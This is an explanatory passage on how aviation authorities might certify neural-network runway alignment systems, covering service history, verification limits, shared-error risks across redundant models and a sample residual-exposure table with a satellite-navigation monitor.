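The authorities' example of useful service history is the hardware for ARINC 429, a data connection that many aircraft use. An applicant has to show how many hours the component has flown, how similar the uses were, what problems occurred and what has changed. A new model has no such record, and retraining it changes the item the record covers. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would also need about 148 years to accumulate 44.3 million hours, and the A330 and A340 fleet still had one triple computer loss at touchdown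 in that many hours. Developers could start building a record early by running the models on ordinary flights without using their outputs.

To claim simplicity, an applicant must show by tests and analysis that the item works correctly under all foreseeable conditions. If this takes extensive investigation, the authorities conclude that the item is not simple. Even the very small network in the runway alignment study does not qualify as simple. It receives images of 8 × 16 pixels, and if each pixel could take only 256 values, there would be about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. Its creators kept it small so that they could analyse it with Marabou, a verification tool for neural networks. Such tools can prove, for example, that small changes to an image have little effect on the output, but they can't prove that the output is right for every runway, because nobody has a complete mathematical description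 of what a runway looks like.

Extra testing provides the most useful supporting argument for a trained model, because developers can directly count how often the models fail together. The authorities value tests of the integrated system because these may reveal unintended behaviour, but do not accept them as a substitute for tolerance. For models A and B, the most informative tests would be flights to runways outside both training sets, with positions checked against surveyed coordinates.

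Crew action helps only if the pilots notice the problem and can correct it in time without exceptional skill. An aircraft 30 metres above the runway on a normal approach touches down about eight seconds later. If both models make the same mistake, the comparator gives no alert, and in fog the pilots may have nothing outside to compare with the display. The authorities add that crew procedures need well-defined scenarios, and designers who know a scenario that well can usually build better protection into the system.

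### The argument in the runway alignment study

Paul and colleagues show how to organise such evidence in a structured argument, which breaks each claim into premises that engineers can check separately. The result is research, not FAA policy. Their argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not fit:

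- **Intent** means that the defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour.
- **Correctness** means that the implementation behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity** means that any part of the implementation not needed for the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the most difficult of these for a neural network, because engineers can't always trace its parts to requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore ask instead that the safety assessment identify every potential failure condition of the component, and that a requirement mitigate each one, either in the component or in the system that receives its output. The table also shows how a shared error could defeat each mitigation.

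| Failure of a network | Mitigation in the study | How a shared error could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong output for a distorted image | Training data include all known variations except deliberate attacks | All three networks lack a variation that nobody listed |
| Image unlike the training data | An input filter blocks the image | All three filters block the same scene, so the aircraft loses steering |
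| Wrong output for a normal image | The system announces a failure if all three outputs disagree for ten cycles | Two networks agree on a wrong position |

The argument for Innocuity only needs to show that suitable requirements exist for the receiving system. Engineers verify separately that the system meets them. Both steps could succeed even if the three networks shared a serious error, because no premise requires their errors to be independent. Adding the premise "no single development error can make two networks give similar wrong outputs" would make it clear that evidence for this premise is missing.

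The argument also depends on a complete list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove. They leave open how to calculate a failure probability for a network and how to test whether a data set represents a complex operating environment. Their data illustrate the second problem. All the images come from one simulated runway and a camera on the right wing, while the proposed system also has cameras on the nose and left wing.

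### A statement of residual exposure for models A and B

Suppose the applicant in the runway example keeps both models and adds a monitor based on satellite navigation, with its own surveyed runway coordinates. If the aircraft is more than 10 metres from the correct path late in the approach, the monitor starts an automatic climb. The system works only at approved runways and stops giving guidance 60 metres above the ground, about 16 seconds before touchdown. At that point, the pilot must see the runway and land by eye, or climb away.

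The independence principle is that no single development error may both make the models' position wrong and prevent the monitor from detecting it. A shortened version of the applicant's statement could look like this:

| Source of shared error | Protection | Remaining exposure | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runway start in the labels | Satellite monitor, approved runways | Path up to 10 metres off when the pilot takes over | Test approaches at every approved runway; pilot can see the runway |
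| Conditions missing from the training images | Satellite monitor | Same path error, more unnecessary climbs | Extra flights in rare conditions and over worn markings |
| Wrong runway dimensions in the navigation database | Separate coordinates in the monitor | Runway changed since the survey | Operator suspends approval when the airport announces work |
| Low sun | No guidance when the sun would shine into the camera | Reflections from wet ground | Satellite monitor can still start a climb |

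The applicant would also record that they rejected a third model because it would learn from the same labels, and guidance below 60 metres because it would leave too little time for recovery. They might install a detector for unfamiliar images but would claim no credit for it.

The authority might still object to relying on the pilot, because it gives little weight to crew action as a protection against development errors. The applicant would have to show that correcting a 10-metre path error by eye is part of a normal landing, even in the worst visibility in which the system may be used.
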